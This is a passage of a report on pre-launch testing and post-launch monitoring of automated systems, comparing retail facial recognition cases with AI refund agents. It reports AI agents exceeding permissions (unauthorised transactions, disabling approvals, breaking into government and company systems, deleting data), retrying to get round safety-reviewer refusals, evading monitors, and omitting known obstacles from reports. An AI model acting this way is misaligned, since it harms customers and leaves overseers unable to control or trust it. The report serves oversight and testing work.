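| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

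The transactions row is the most relevant one for a retailer whose agent pays refunds. Without the policy, Sol's rate for transactions was twice its overall rate. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so the percentages do not predict how often an agent would fail in ordinary work. They do show that an overall rate can hide the failure that matters most to a particular deployer.

The confirmation policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four fifths but its data leaks by only about a third. A purchase is an obvious point to ask for confirmation, but an agent can attach a confidential file to a routine email with nothing to mark that step as important.

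### What a person's approval is worth

In a shop, a guard can intervene between an alert and a confrontation. If the refund agent can freeze accounts on its own authority, nobody has that chance, and the agent can make many mistakes at once. If a fault at the courier marked 400 lost parcels as delivered, the agent could wrongly freeze 400 accounts overnight, while a guard can stop only one shopper at a time. However, the retailer could unfreeze all 400 within minutes of noticing, and nobody would have been led out of a shop in front of their neighbours.

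Having an employee approve each freeze protects customers only if the employee checks the evidence, and the deployer cannot tell from the approval rate whether that happens. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 freezes, of which 50 are wrong. An employee who checks perfectly rejects those 50 and approves 95%. One who rejects 50 at random has the same approval rate but stops only two or three of the wrong freezes. As with Bunnings' reviewers, the deployer could tell the two apart only by rechecking cases or planting some with known answers.

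The employee may also have little to check. If the screen shows only the agent's summary and an "approve" button, the employee is judging how convincing the summary is. In the face-matching experiments, a computer's one-line verdict swayed people. A fluent paragraph of reasons might sway them more, though the experiments did not test that.

People sometimes remove the approval step. Matt Shumer, a user who blamed GPT-5.6 Sol for deleting files, acknowledged running it in a "full-access mode" that let it work directly on his computer, eWeek reports. Agents can also remove the step. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to set up an hourly helper that would repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission on the connected services and turned off approval for individual actions.

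A second AI model can review an agent's actions in place of a person. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a feature called Auto-review blocks commands that the reviewing model judges unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything similar. When OpenAI tested what happened after such a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In another test, where the obstacle came from the workplace software, such as a message denying access, Sol looked for a way round in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

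Most of those situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off other safeguards that might have stopped the agents. Still, the shops had no equivalent of this problem, because the software does not try another way of having a shopper removed after a guard rejects an alert.

### The same name can mean a different model

Facial recognition systems also change, as when Rite Aid switched vendors and Foodstuffs raised its threshold, but an agent's behaviour can change without any decision by the deployer, and the new version may keep the old name. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol while people using Codex and ChatGPT Work stayed on the July version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). Two employees of the same retailer could therefore test different models under the name GPT-5.6 Sol.

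A newer model isn't always safer. In OpenAI's tests of coding agents, GPT-5.6 tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. GPT-6 Astra did better when OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work. OpenAI cut each conversation off at a certain point and had both models produce the next turn. An automated monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, meaning acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times, but flags for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, were more common with Astra.

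At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a million tasks would still produce about 630 serious flags. Each flag is also more like a shop alert than a confirmed error, because it records the monitor's judgement. A lower count could mean that the model behaves better or that the monitor misses more. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade monitoring when testers instruct it to. Some of the improvement is probably real, since Astra also did better in tests based on actions and outcomes. The drop in flags also held when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

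### Reports that leave out the problem

Rite Aid employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts, so the gap in the records was at least visible. An AI agent can file a report on every case, but its reports on its own work may be wrong.

In one test, OpenAI gave models a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool was broken. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's summary of its November safety report, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), rates the later GPT-6.2 models about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

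OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the omissions rose in two tests, where the obstacle might be a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce them, but a retailer that builds its own refund agent on the same model would have to write and test such instructions itself.

Suppose the refund agent cannot open the courier's photograph of the doorstep, but refuses the claim anyway and writes "delivery evidence reviewed". The employee who approves the freeze and the auditor who samples the file a month later both see a file that looks complete. This is worse than leaving the form blank, because the auditor would notice a blank form and know what to check.

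An auditor could detect the false statement from the agent's log, which can record every file the agent tried to open, every command it ran, the account it changed and the time to the second. The log could show that the photograph never loaded. The FTC had far less information when it examined Rite Aid's alerts. But a log would not show that the courier had left the parcel next door. As with a mistaken enrolment, somebody would have to check the record against what happened.

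### Twelve weeks before anyone told the government

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

OpenAI had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual public safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public material. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs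 from the public.

The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI identified the breach within 54 days, then took at least 29 more to tell the agency. The last nine days passed inside the government. Better detection could have shortened only the first period. The other 38 days or more were a failure of escalation, and the warning would have sat in the public inbox just as long if it had concerned a human hacker.

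OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, apologises for the unauthorised access and accepts that the company should have responded better. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

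Two other incidents suggest that the delay was not an isolated case, though the evidence for them is weaker because it comes largely from unnamed people. In July, an OpenAI agent spent days breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted.

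Another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the takeover for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but that denial does not cover the alleged pressure from executives.

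None of these agents was serving customers, and OpenAI was both the developer and the user. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a retailer's agent would harm someone. But they show that even a company with detailed logs and strong technical skills can take weeks to find an agent's intrusion, and weeks more to tell the affected organisation.

### Are shop cameras too simple to teach anything?

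A sceptic could object that retail facial recognition is too different from AI agents for the comparison to be useful. A shop's software only compares faces, whereas an agent can delete a database, write a misleading report or look for a way round a refusal. Rite Aid's false matches came largely from blurred pictures and an oversized watchlist, and knowing how to take clearer pictures of shoplifters does not help anyone supervise an agent.

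Much of this is right. The shop cases don't show how to handle an agent that exceeds its permissions, so a deployer that learned only from them would miss some of the most serious risks in OpenAI's tests. Agents could also be safer than a camera because they can ask for information. The refund agent could ask the courier for the photograph, or ask the customer a question, before freezing anything.

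The retailers' failures were mostly organisational. Rite Aid did not enforce its own rules, and Sainsbury's managers made the same mistake in one shop after another. Neither failure depended on how the software compared faces, so a retailer could repeat both with an AI agent that handles refunds. The Medicare breach also suggests an organisational failure, since at least 38 days were lost after OpenAI had found the problem.

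This reply can be overstated. Regulators collect contracts, staff manuals and emails, so they are likely to find organisational failures in any case they investigate. Better technology can also make a large difference. In OpenAI's workplace tests, giving GPT-5.6 Sol a confirmation policy cut its unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, while replacing it with GPT-6 Astra, without any policy, cut them to 3.4%. A deployer that could make only one of these changes should have replaced the model. But it would have needed both results to know that, and Rite Aid twice adopted a facial recognition system without asking for any test results.

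## How should a deployer test a system before it acts on people?

Before a system can affect anyone, a deployer should run it on realistic cases without acting on the results, and check those results against independent evidence. The deployer should also decide in advance how many errors to accept. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid expanded its system after a pilot in which it never counted the false matches. The order that settled the case lists in detail what a deployer should do instead.

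### What the FTC required of Rite Aid

Rite Aid had to complete a written assessment of the risks to customers before it could use facial recognition again after the five-year ban, or use any other automated biometric system for security. It had to repeat the assessment at least once a year. Most of what the FTC told it to assess corresponds to a failure alleged in the complaint.

| What the assessment must cover | The alleged failure it answers |
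|---|---|
| What happens to customers when the system is wrong, including what staff or the police may do | Rite Aid listed only "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance" as a risk |
| Whether anyone has tested the system by reliable methods in similar conditions | Rite Aid asked neither vendor for test results |
| Which pictures, people and equipment make errors more likely | Its cameras often took blurry pictures and did not adjust to daylight |
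| Whether some groups will suffer more errors, partly because of where the stores are | Rite Aid never checked, either before launch or afterwards |
| Whether customers can avoid the system and still use the shop | Rite Aid kept the system secret |

Rite Aid also had to put a qualified employee in charge and give the assessment to its board every year. These requirements address another weakness, which is that nobody at the company seems to have collected the scattered reports of false matches.

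Besides reviewing other people's tests, Rite Aid had to run its own before launch and every year afterwards. The tests had to closely reproduce real conditions, including the part employees play, and use only people who had expressly consented. They had to determine how often the system was wrong, what caused the errors, and whether the error rate differed significantly between groups. Testers had to look for proof beyond the system's output, such as a government identity document. A tester who only compares the two pictures the system matched may repeat the software's mistake.

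The order forbids Rite Aid from launching a system without sound scientific evidence that its outputs "are likely to be accurate", but sets no maximum error rate. Read literally, this might allow a system like the one in the earlier example shop, where 64% of alerts were correct. A deployer should therefore set its own limit before it sees any results, because managers who have already paid for a system will be tempted to accept whatever figure the test produces.

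### Why a vendor's figures are not enough

Two other FTC cases show why a buyer should check a vendor's claims. IntelliVision sells facial recognition software used in home security systems. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, it advertised "zero gender or racial bias" from late 2018 to early 2024, although its error rates in NIST's tests varied by sex and region of birth. It also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but in December 2023 it was not among NIST's top 100 for false non-match rate, the share of genuine matches that the software misses.

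The FTC also alleges that IntelliVision claimed to have trained its software on "millions of faces" but used pictures of about 100,000 people and computer-made variants of those pictures. The company settled, and the FTC made the order final in January 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reports. IntelliVision now needs competent and reliable testing to support any claim it makes about accuracy or bias.

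NIST publishes its results online, so IntelliVision's customers could have checked its ranking themselves. But a shop would also need the false match rate.

A buyer also needs to ask what a vendor means by "bias". Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that a reasonable consumer could take "zero gender or racial bias" to mean equal rates of both false positives and false negatives. Software can meet one of these standards and fail the other. For example, it might miss 5% of enrolled men and 5% of enrolled women, but wrongly flag women at ten times the rate of men.

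The second case concerns Evolv, which makes walk-through weapons scanners used in more than 800 American schools. The FTC alleges that in October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%.

Evolv promoted a test report as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleges that Evolv helped design the experiment and worked with the testers to remove negative findings (Ferguson, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2024). Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and said the FTC had not challenged its technology's "fundamental effectiveness" (SecurityInfoWatch, *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, 2024). The case was about advertising, so the settlement does not establish how well the scanners work.

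The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts, but excluded any that had piloted the scanners for at least 30 days before buying. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gives no reason for the exclusion. Presumably a school can judge a scanner after using it for a month, though that depends on what the school measured.

New York tested Evolv's scanners in its subway for 30 days. Police reported 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, a rate of 4.29%, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The scans turned up 12 knives and no guns, CBS News reports. If each knife set off one alarm, 118 of the 130 alarms (91%) were false. The police could not know how many weapons the scanners missed unless they searched people who passed without an alarm or sent officers through with test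 weapons.

### What to put in the contract

The order required Rite Aid's contracts to make vendors supply everything it needed for its assessment. Other deployers can ask for the same, and the cases suggest some specific terms:

- The exact version of the software, and the name under which the vendor submitted it to NIST. In October 2026, NIST began requiring new entrants to its database-search tests to meet a minimum standard in one-to-one comparisons first, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. Entry is therefore a sign of basic competence, but not of how the software would perform in a particular shop.
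- Every test report in full, including bad results, with the names of those who designed, paid for and edited it.
- The number of comparisons, alerts and errors for each group of people, at the threshold the deployer will use.
- The right to run and publish its own tests, and to export each alert's time, place, score and enrolment.
- Notice before any change to the model or threshold, with enough time to test it.
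- The right to leave without penalty if the system fails an agreed test. Evolv's contracts generally tied schools in for several years.

A small retailer may not be able to negotiate all of this, but it should not rely on an advertised accuracy of 99.9% if the vendor refuses to put that figure in the contract.

### A trial in which nobody acts

In a trial without consequences, the system runs as it would after launch, but its alerts go to trained checkers instead of guards. Nobody approaches a customer or makes a note against their name. The shop in the earlier example, with 2,000 visitors and between five and six alerts a day, would collect 300 alerts in about eight weeks.

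Two checkers should judge each alert without seeing the score, the alleged offence or each other's answer. The retailer should mix in pairs of faces that the software rejected, so that the checkers cannot assume every pair is a match. Some alerts will remain unsettled, so the retailer should report the share of false alerts as a range. If the checkers find 30 false alerts in 300 and cannot decide on another 20, the range is 10% to 17%.

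A retailer cannot confirm who shoppers are from pictures alone, and asking them for identification would mean approaching them. A second test avoids this problem by using volunteers whose identities the retailer knows. The retailer enrols some of them on a test watchlist, using stills from its own cameras and employees' phones, including some taken at night. Posed portraits would make the system look better than it is. The volunteers then walk into the store repeatedly, and the retailer counts the missed and false matches.

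A trial that scans ordinary shoppers' faces is intrusive even if nobody acts on the alerts. Under the order, Rite Aid could have tested the system only on people who consented. Retailers elsewhere still need a legal basis for collecting the data.

### How many cases are enough?

A trial that finds 30 false alerts in 300 gives an estimated rate of 10%, but another 300 alerts would probably give a slightly different number. For an error rate p measured in n cases, the usual 95% margin of error is about

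1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.10 and n = 300, the margin of error is 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points either way. The true rate of false alerts is plausibly between 6.6% and 13.4%, so the trial does not show that the system meets a 10% limit. A trial of 300 alerts would show this only if the checkers found no more than about 20 false ones.

The formula fails when there are no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. Suppose 3,000 innocent visitors pass the camera without a false alert. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of this would be 0.999^3,000, or just under 5%. The retailer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. More generally, finding no errors in n cases supports a rate below about 3/n. If one visitor sets off a false alert, the retailer needs about 4,750 visitors to support the same claim.

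These figures are for all visitors combined, and the trial supports weaker claims about each group. If 300 of the 3,000 visitors are Black women and none of them triggers a false alert, the result supports only a rate below 1% for that group. To show that five groups each have a rate below one in 1,000, the retailer would need 3,000 people from each, or 15,000 in total. If 5% of alerts are false in one group and 10% in another, a trial needs about 435 alerts from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

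The calculations assume that the test cases resemble those the system will process after launch. A trial in June does not show how the cameras perform on a dark December afternoon. The calculations also assume that the system stays the same throughout, and that the retailer fixes the sample size in advance instead of stopping when the results look good.

Another assumption is that the cases are independent, but a single bad picture can cause many false alerts. Suppose the 300 alerts come from 60 enrolments with five alerts each, and alerts from the same enrolment have a correlation of 0.5. The trial then provides about as much information as 100 independent alerts, and the margin grows from 3.4 points to 5.9. Three thousand visits by the same 500 regular customers would also provide much less information than visits by 3,000 different people.

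The test also depends on the checkers judging matches correctly. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, untrained volunteers overlooked 21% of false matches at the strictest threshold. If a deployer's checkers did the same, 30 recorded false alerts would imply about 38 actual ones, raising the rate from 10% to nearly 13%.

### Testing the reviewers and the records

A retailer can measure how often its employees catch errors by mixing pairs of pictures known to show different people into their normal work, laid out like real alerts. If employees reject 79 of 100 planted errors, the catch rate is 79%, give or take eight points. The planted errors should include hard lookalikes as well as easy ones. The retailer should also add some difficult true matches, because otherwise an employee could pass by rejecting everything.

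The planted errors must not lead to a real confrontation, so the trial without consequences is the safest time to use them. They should also be rare, because a hundred in one week could make employees more alert than usual. In a chain with 50 reviewers, 100 planted errors are enough to judge the procedure, but two per person are too few to judge an individual.

Mistaken enrolments need a different test. The retailer can draw 300 entries from the watchlist at random and compare each with the till records and video. If nine lack good evidence, about 3% of the list is unsupported, give or take two percentage points. The retailer can also send the people who approve enrolments a staged clip of a man walking out with goods he has paid for, and see whether anyone asks for the till record.

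A shop can test whether guards find the right person by having a volunteer set off an alert and then join several people in similar jackets. The guard writes down whom they would approach. Sixty exercises without a mistake would suggest only that the error rate is below 5%, and ruling out a rate of one in 500 would take about 1,500 exercises without a mistake. Such exercises can expose a bad procedure, but a shop could hardly run enough of them to prove that a procedure is safe.

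The retailer should test each of these steps, because testing only the software can miss most of the harm. Suppose a chain gets 1,000 alerts. Of these, 100 are false matches, and employees wrongly confirm 21 of them. The other 900 are correct matches, but 3% of them, or 27, are for people enrolled by mistake. If employees confirm all 900, guards make 921 approaches. If they pick the wrong person in 1% of those, they accuse about nine bystanders. In total, the chain accuses about 57 innocent people, only 21 of them because of a false match by the software.

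### Testing the refund agent

The online retailer in the earlier example can test its refund agent in a similar way. For a month, the agent reads all 10,000 claims and records what it would do, while employees continue to decide them. Investigators then check every freeze the agent proposes, using the courier's photographs and original account records instead of the agent's summary. They also check a sample of the other claims for missed fraud and wrongful refusals.

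If the agent has the error rates assumed earlier, it will propose 189 freezes, 99 of them for honest customers. That is 1% of the 9,900 honest claims. If the retailer's limit is one in 1,000, the agent fails the test with ten times that rate. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit, in a month with the same number of claims, it could wrongly propose no more than four freezes.

The retailer should report each type of action separately, because a mistaken request for information does much less harm than a mistaken freeze. The agent's permissions should depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

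| Action | Harm if wrong | Before it passes a test | After it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more information | A short delay | Acts alone | Acts alone |
| Pay a refund | A loss to the retailer | Acts alone up to £30 | Acts alone up to a higher limit |
| Refuse a refund | An honest customer loses money | Drafts a decision for an employee | Acts alone, but the customer can appeal to a person |
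| Freeze an account | A customer loses access to orders and store credit | Only recommends | Acts after an employee has checked the original records |

The retailer should enforce these limits through the agent's access rights, so that an agent that isn't allowed to freeze accounts has no means of doing so. A written instruction is weaker because an agent can violate it. One agent deleted PocketOS's data despite an instruction not to run destructive commands.

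A silent trial does not show what happens when the agent acts. The retailer can test this on a copy of its systems with invented customers. The test cases can include two customers called Maria Jones, a missing courier photograph and an order system that refuses the agent access. Testers should compare the agent's report with its log and the final state of each account. They should also run each case several times, since an agent may handle the same claim differently each time. If it freezes the wrong Maria Jones in one run out of 20, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the problem. However, running 300 claims ten times still tests only 300 different claims.

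The retailer needs to retest after any change to the model, its instructions (the "prompt") or its tools, even if the model's name stays the same. It can run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 past claims and examine only those where they disagree. If they disagree on 40, an investigator can check them in a few days. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the retailer should also keep a set of claims whose correct outcome it has established independently. It should hide some of these from the people who write the prompt, who might otherwise tune it to pass the test. Until the new version passes, it should recommend freezes but not impose them.

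### Which steps are legal duties?

The FTC's order binds only Rite Aid and the businesses Rite Aid controls. It covers only biometric systems, so it would not have applied to a refund agent, even one at Rite Aid. In its advice to other businesses, the FTC says the case demonstrates "the need to test, assess, and monitor" such systems, but this advice is not a rule.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Written assessment before launch and every year | Legal duty for Rite Aid. The Australian tribunal also held that Bunnings should have made a formal risk assessment |
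| Tests in realistic conditions, checked against independent proof | Legal duty for Rite Aid |
| Checking a vendor's claims | Evidence from the allegations against IntelliVision and Evolv |
| Measuring how well reviewers catch errors | Evidence from face-matching experiments; planting errors is an inference about how to do it |
| Sample sizes | Mathematics, if the assumptions hold |
| Trials without consequences, staged alerts, limits on the agent and retesting after each change | Inference from the retail cases and OpenAI's tests |

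The American position may also weaken. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company. The FTC acted under a White House directive to review all its past orders, which would include the Rite Aid order, for undue burdens on AI innovation. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that a British bill on facial recognition would cover law enforcement and some safeguarding uses, and that a separate code is planned for businesses.

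### Cost, delay and small deployers

The refund trial would be fairly cheap. An investigator would need about 95 hours to check the 189 proposed freezes at half an hour each, plus time for the sample of other claims. Delaying the freezes would also cost the retailer £5,400 in the month if employees missed all 90 frauds that the agent would have caught, at £60 each. But the delay would avoid freezing 99 honest customers' accounts.

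Waiting is harder to justify in a shop where violence is common. If Scarlatti's estimate for the New Zealand trial is right, facial recognition prevented about four serious incidents per store in seven months, so an eight-week silent trial would mean failing to prevent about one per store. As a compromise, a shop could send staff alerts about a few people with well-documented histories of violence, and tell staff to do no more than keep their distance and call a colleague. Those alerts could still affect how staff treat people, so they would fall outside the silent trial.

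Large trials can be expensive. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 on a live trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces, or about 64p a face. The trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. It therefore cast doubt on the technology's benefits, which a test of accuracy alone would not have done, but London is still expanding its use.

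A small shop may never collect enough alerts to test a system by itself. At the average rate in the New Zealand trial, one alert every three days, a shop would need about two and a half years to collect 300 alerts. Several shops with the same software could pay for a joint test, provided each still checked its own cameras and watchlist. A shop with 50 enrolments can check the evidence for each one in a few days. It can also tell staff never to order anyone out because of an alert alone, which limits the harm from errors it cannot measure.

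## How should a deployer notice harm and stop it after launch?

After launch, a deployer should check a random sample of alerts itself, because it cannot rely on employees' forms and customers' complaints alone to find its errors. Its software should suspend an enrolment, or facial recognition in a whole shop, when either shows clear signs of trouble. Somebody with no stake in the theft figures should then decide whether to lift the suspension.

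### Estimating errors from incomplete forms

Suppose a chain's system sends 900 alerts in a month. Employees record an outcome for 300 of them and mark 120 of those, or 40%, as false matches. As at Rite Aid, the unresolved alerts leave a wide range for the true share, from 13% (120 of 900) if none of them were false matches to 80% (720 of 900) if all of them were.

Requiring employees to complete every form could make the figures less reliable. If they clear part of the backlog by marking 300 old alerts "good match" without checking them, the recorded share of false matches falls from 40% to 20%, even though the system is no more accurate.

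The chain can get a much better estimate by having a computer pick 100 of the 600 unresolved alerts at random and a trained checker examine them. If 25 of the 100 are false, about 150 of the 600 probably are. Adding the 120 that employees reported gives 270 false alerts out of 900, or 30%. The sample's margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points, so the share of false alerts among all 900 is plausibly between 24% and 36%. At five minutes each, the checks would take just over eight hours.

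The checker should also sample the 180 alerts that employees marked as correct. If six out of 60 are false, about 18 of the 180 probably are, which raises the overall estimate to 32%.

A checker has to review the pictures before they are deleted. Foodstuffs deleted its new pictures by midnight, so a monthly check would have come too late. A chain with the same rule could check three or four random alerts each day before deleting the pictures.

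Staff reports can miss much of the harm that occurs. In *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals had recorded known cases of harm from a review of 770 patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. Hospitals' own systems had missed 49% of the 266 events in the follow-up, and another 16% were unclear, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). Staff often did not think of the event as harm, or said it was not standard practice to record it. A guard who follows an innocent customer around a shop and then loses interest may also think there is nothing to report.

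Complaints and random checks tend to find different problems. A hospital study, *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records*, found 441 patients with adverse events by reviewing records, and 348 who were the subject of complaints, claims or incident reports. Only 16 were in both groups. Some of the reports probably concerned something other than medical harm, so the record review did not necessarily miss harm to the other 332 patients. But a hospital that used only one method would have overlooked hundreds of patients found by the other.

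### Warning signs and stop rules

A random sample of alerts can estimate the error rate, but it is slow to find a single bad picture. Software can search every alert within seconds for suspicious patterns like those the FTC found in Rite Aid's data.

Each warning sign needs a stop rule, an owner and a deadline. The limits below are examples, and a chain should set its own from its trial results.

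| Warning sign | Immediate action | Owner and task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enrolment sets off alerts in two shops too far apart for one person to have visited both | The software suspends the enrolment everywhere | The watchlist manager compares the pictures | One working day |
| An enrolment sets off more than ten alerts in a day | The software suspends the enrolment everywhere | The watchlist manager compares the pictures | One working day |
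| An employee expels someone when the instruction was to observe | The employee loses access to alerts | The area manager finds out why | Two working days |
| Employees leave over 20% of a shop's weekly alerts without an outcome | The shop stops receiving alerts | The store manager completes the records and a checker samples them | Before alerts resume |
| Staff accuse an innocent person | The shop stops receiving alerts | The head of complaints finds the cause and checks whether other shops share it | Three working days |
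| The monthly sample shows more false alerts than the chain's limit | All shops stop receiving alerts | A director outside loss prevention orders a new test | Before alerts resume |

At Rite Aid, one enrolment set off about 180 alerts a day. If those alerts arrived evenly over a 12-hour trading day, a limit of ten would have stopped them within the first hour.

Under a slower rule in the FTC's order, Rite Aid would have had to review the watchlist of any future system at least once a month and remove any picture with two or more wrong alerts. A picture that sets off 180 alerts a day could cause more than 5,000 between two monthly reviews.

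#### When a stop rule removes good enrolments

The FTC's limit of two wrong alerts is also stricter than it looks. In the earlier example of a shop with 2,000 visitors a day and a false match rate of one in a million, each enrolment sets off 0.002 false alerts a day. In a chain of 20 such shops with a shared watchlist, that becomes 0.04 a day, or 1.2 in 30 days. If false alerts occur at random, the chance that a perfectly good enrolment sets off at least two in that time is

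1 − e^(−1.2) × (1 + 1.2) = 34%

The chain would therefore lose a third of its good enrolments in the first month, assuming it noticed every false alert. At a false match rate of one in 100 million, it would lose fewer than one in 10,000. The rule is workable only for a chain with very accurate software, a short watchlist or separate lists for each shop. That seems a reasonable condition for a system that can get people thrown out of shops.

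Other rules will also produce false alarms. A camera whose clock is wrong could make two ordinary visits look impossibly close together. Suspending one enrolment for a day has little downside, so the software can do it without human approval.

Switching off facial recognition in a whole shop is riskier. If the estimate from the New Zealand trial is right, a week's pause would lead to about one extra serious incident for every eight shops that paused. A chain could reduce this risk by keeping the alerts about known violent offenders, as it could during a trial before launch.

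#### The pressure to switch it back on

Managers will often want to restart a system before anyone has found the fault. A loss-prevention team can point to the thieves it caught last month, while many of the people it wrongly accused never complained. Kmart kept extending its system even though its checklists repeatedly showed that an assessment was missing.

A manager whose bonus depends on theft figures should therefore not decide when alerts resume. The system should stay off until somebody outside the manager's team signs a written justification for restarting it. The chain should also count how often managers override a stop rule. Frequent overrides could mean that the limits are too strict or that managers are ignoring them, and reviewing a sample of the suspended enrolments would help show which.

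No retailer in the earlier cases has published a comparison of shops with and without such rules. Rite Aid's data shows that a limit on alerts would have caught some very bad enrolments, but it doesn't show how many good ones the limit would have suspended.

### From the shop floor to the board

The man in the earlier example paid for a drill but ended up on a watchlist. When he returns, a guard tells him he stole it. He says he paid and offers to show the payment on his phone.

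The guard should be free to let the man carry on shopping without first proving that the enrolment was a mistake. Rite Aid told employees to follow the instruction if they believed the match was accurate, but that test doesn't help here, because the match is accurate and the accusation is still false. Managers should not rank guards by the number of people they remove, or punish them for letting a real thief stay.

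The evidence for protecting the guard again comes from hospitals. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that punitive workplaces, heavy workloads and a lack of feedback discouraged staff from reporting incidents. It's reasonable to expect the same of guards, though the review covered only reporting, not whether staff would refuse a doubtful instruction.

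Next, the guard phones a named duty manager, who can suspend the enrolment in every shop at once. The rota should name someone for every hour the shops are open. One person should be able to suspend an enrolment, but restoring it should require two people. A named person at head office should have the same power over a whole shop.

The guard also gives the man a card with a reference number, the time of the alert and the retailer's phone number. British shoppers have had to go back and forth between the shop and Facewatch to learn what happened. Here the retailer takes the complaint and gets whatever it needs from the vendor. The retailer can find the alert from the time and place, so the man does not have to send anyone a copy of his passport.

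The retailer's first task is to save the evidence: the alert, the original video and the till record. The FTC's order gave Rite Aid seven days to confirm that it had received a complaint and another 30 to answer it. Facewatch deletes alerts after seven days, so a retailer could meet both deadlines and still lose the alert.

Once the till record shows that the man paid, the retailer has to correct his record everywhere it was sent, which may include other branches, other companies and the police. The vendor should keep a list of recipients and get confirmation from each that it has deleted the entry. The retailer should also mark the original report as false, or an employee at another branch could enrol him again from the same video. Then it should check the other people the same manager enrolled, since that manager may have missed other payments.

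The retailer should tell the man in writing what went wrong, who received his record and when they deleted it. This is harder if an audit finds the mistake and he has never complained. The retailer may not know his name, and once it deletes his template, the software can no longer recognise him. Often the only chance to tell someone how to challenge an accusation is when staff make it.

Finally, senior managers need to know about his case and others like it. The FTC's order requires a yearly report to the board, but a fault could remain for months before the next one. A monthly report could give the estimated share of false alerts with its range, the number of people wrongly accused, the mistaken enrolments found, the time taken to correct them and every override of a stop rule.

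### Why telling people helps to find errors

Only the man with the drill knows for certain that he paid. If the retailer had written to him when it enrolled him, he could have sent his bank statement before a guard confronted him.

The FTC's order would have required Rite Aid to give such a notice, explaining why it had enrolled the person, how long it would keep the picture, how to get a copy and where to complain. The order also required a written notice whenever staff acted on an alert in a way that could harm someone. Rite Aid could omit either notice if safety concerns or the nature of the incident prevented it.

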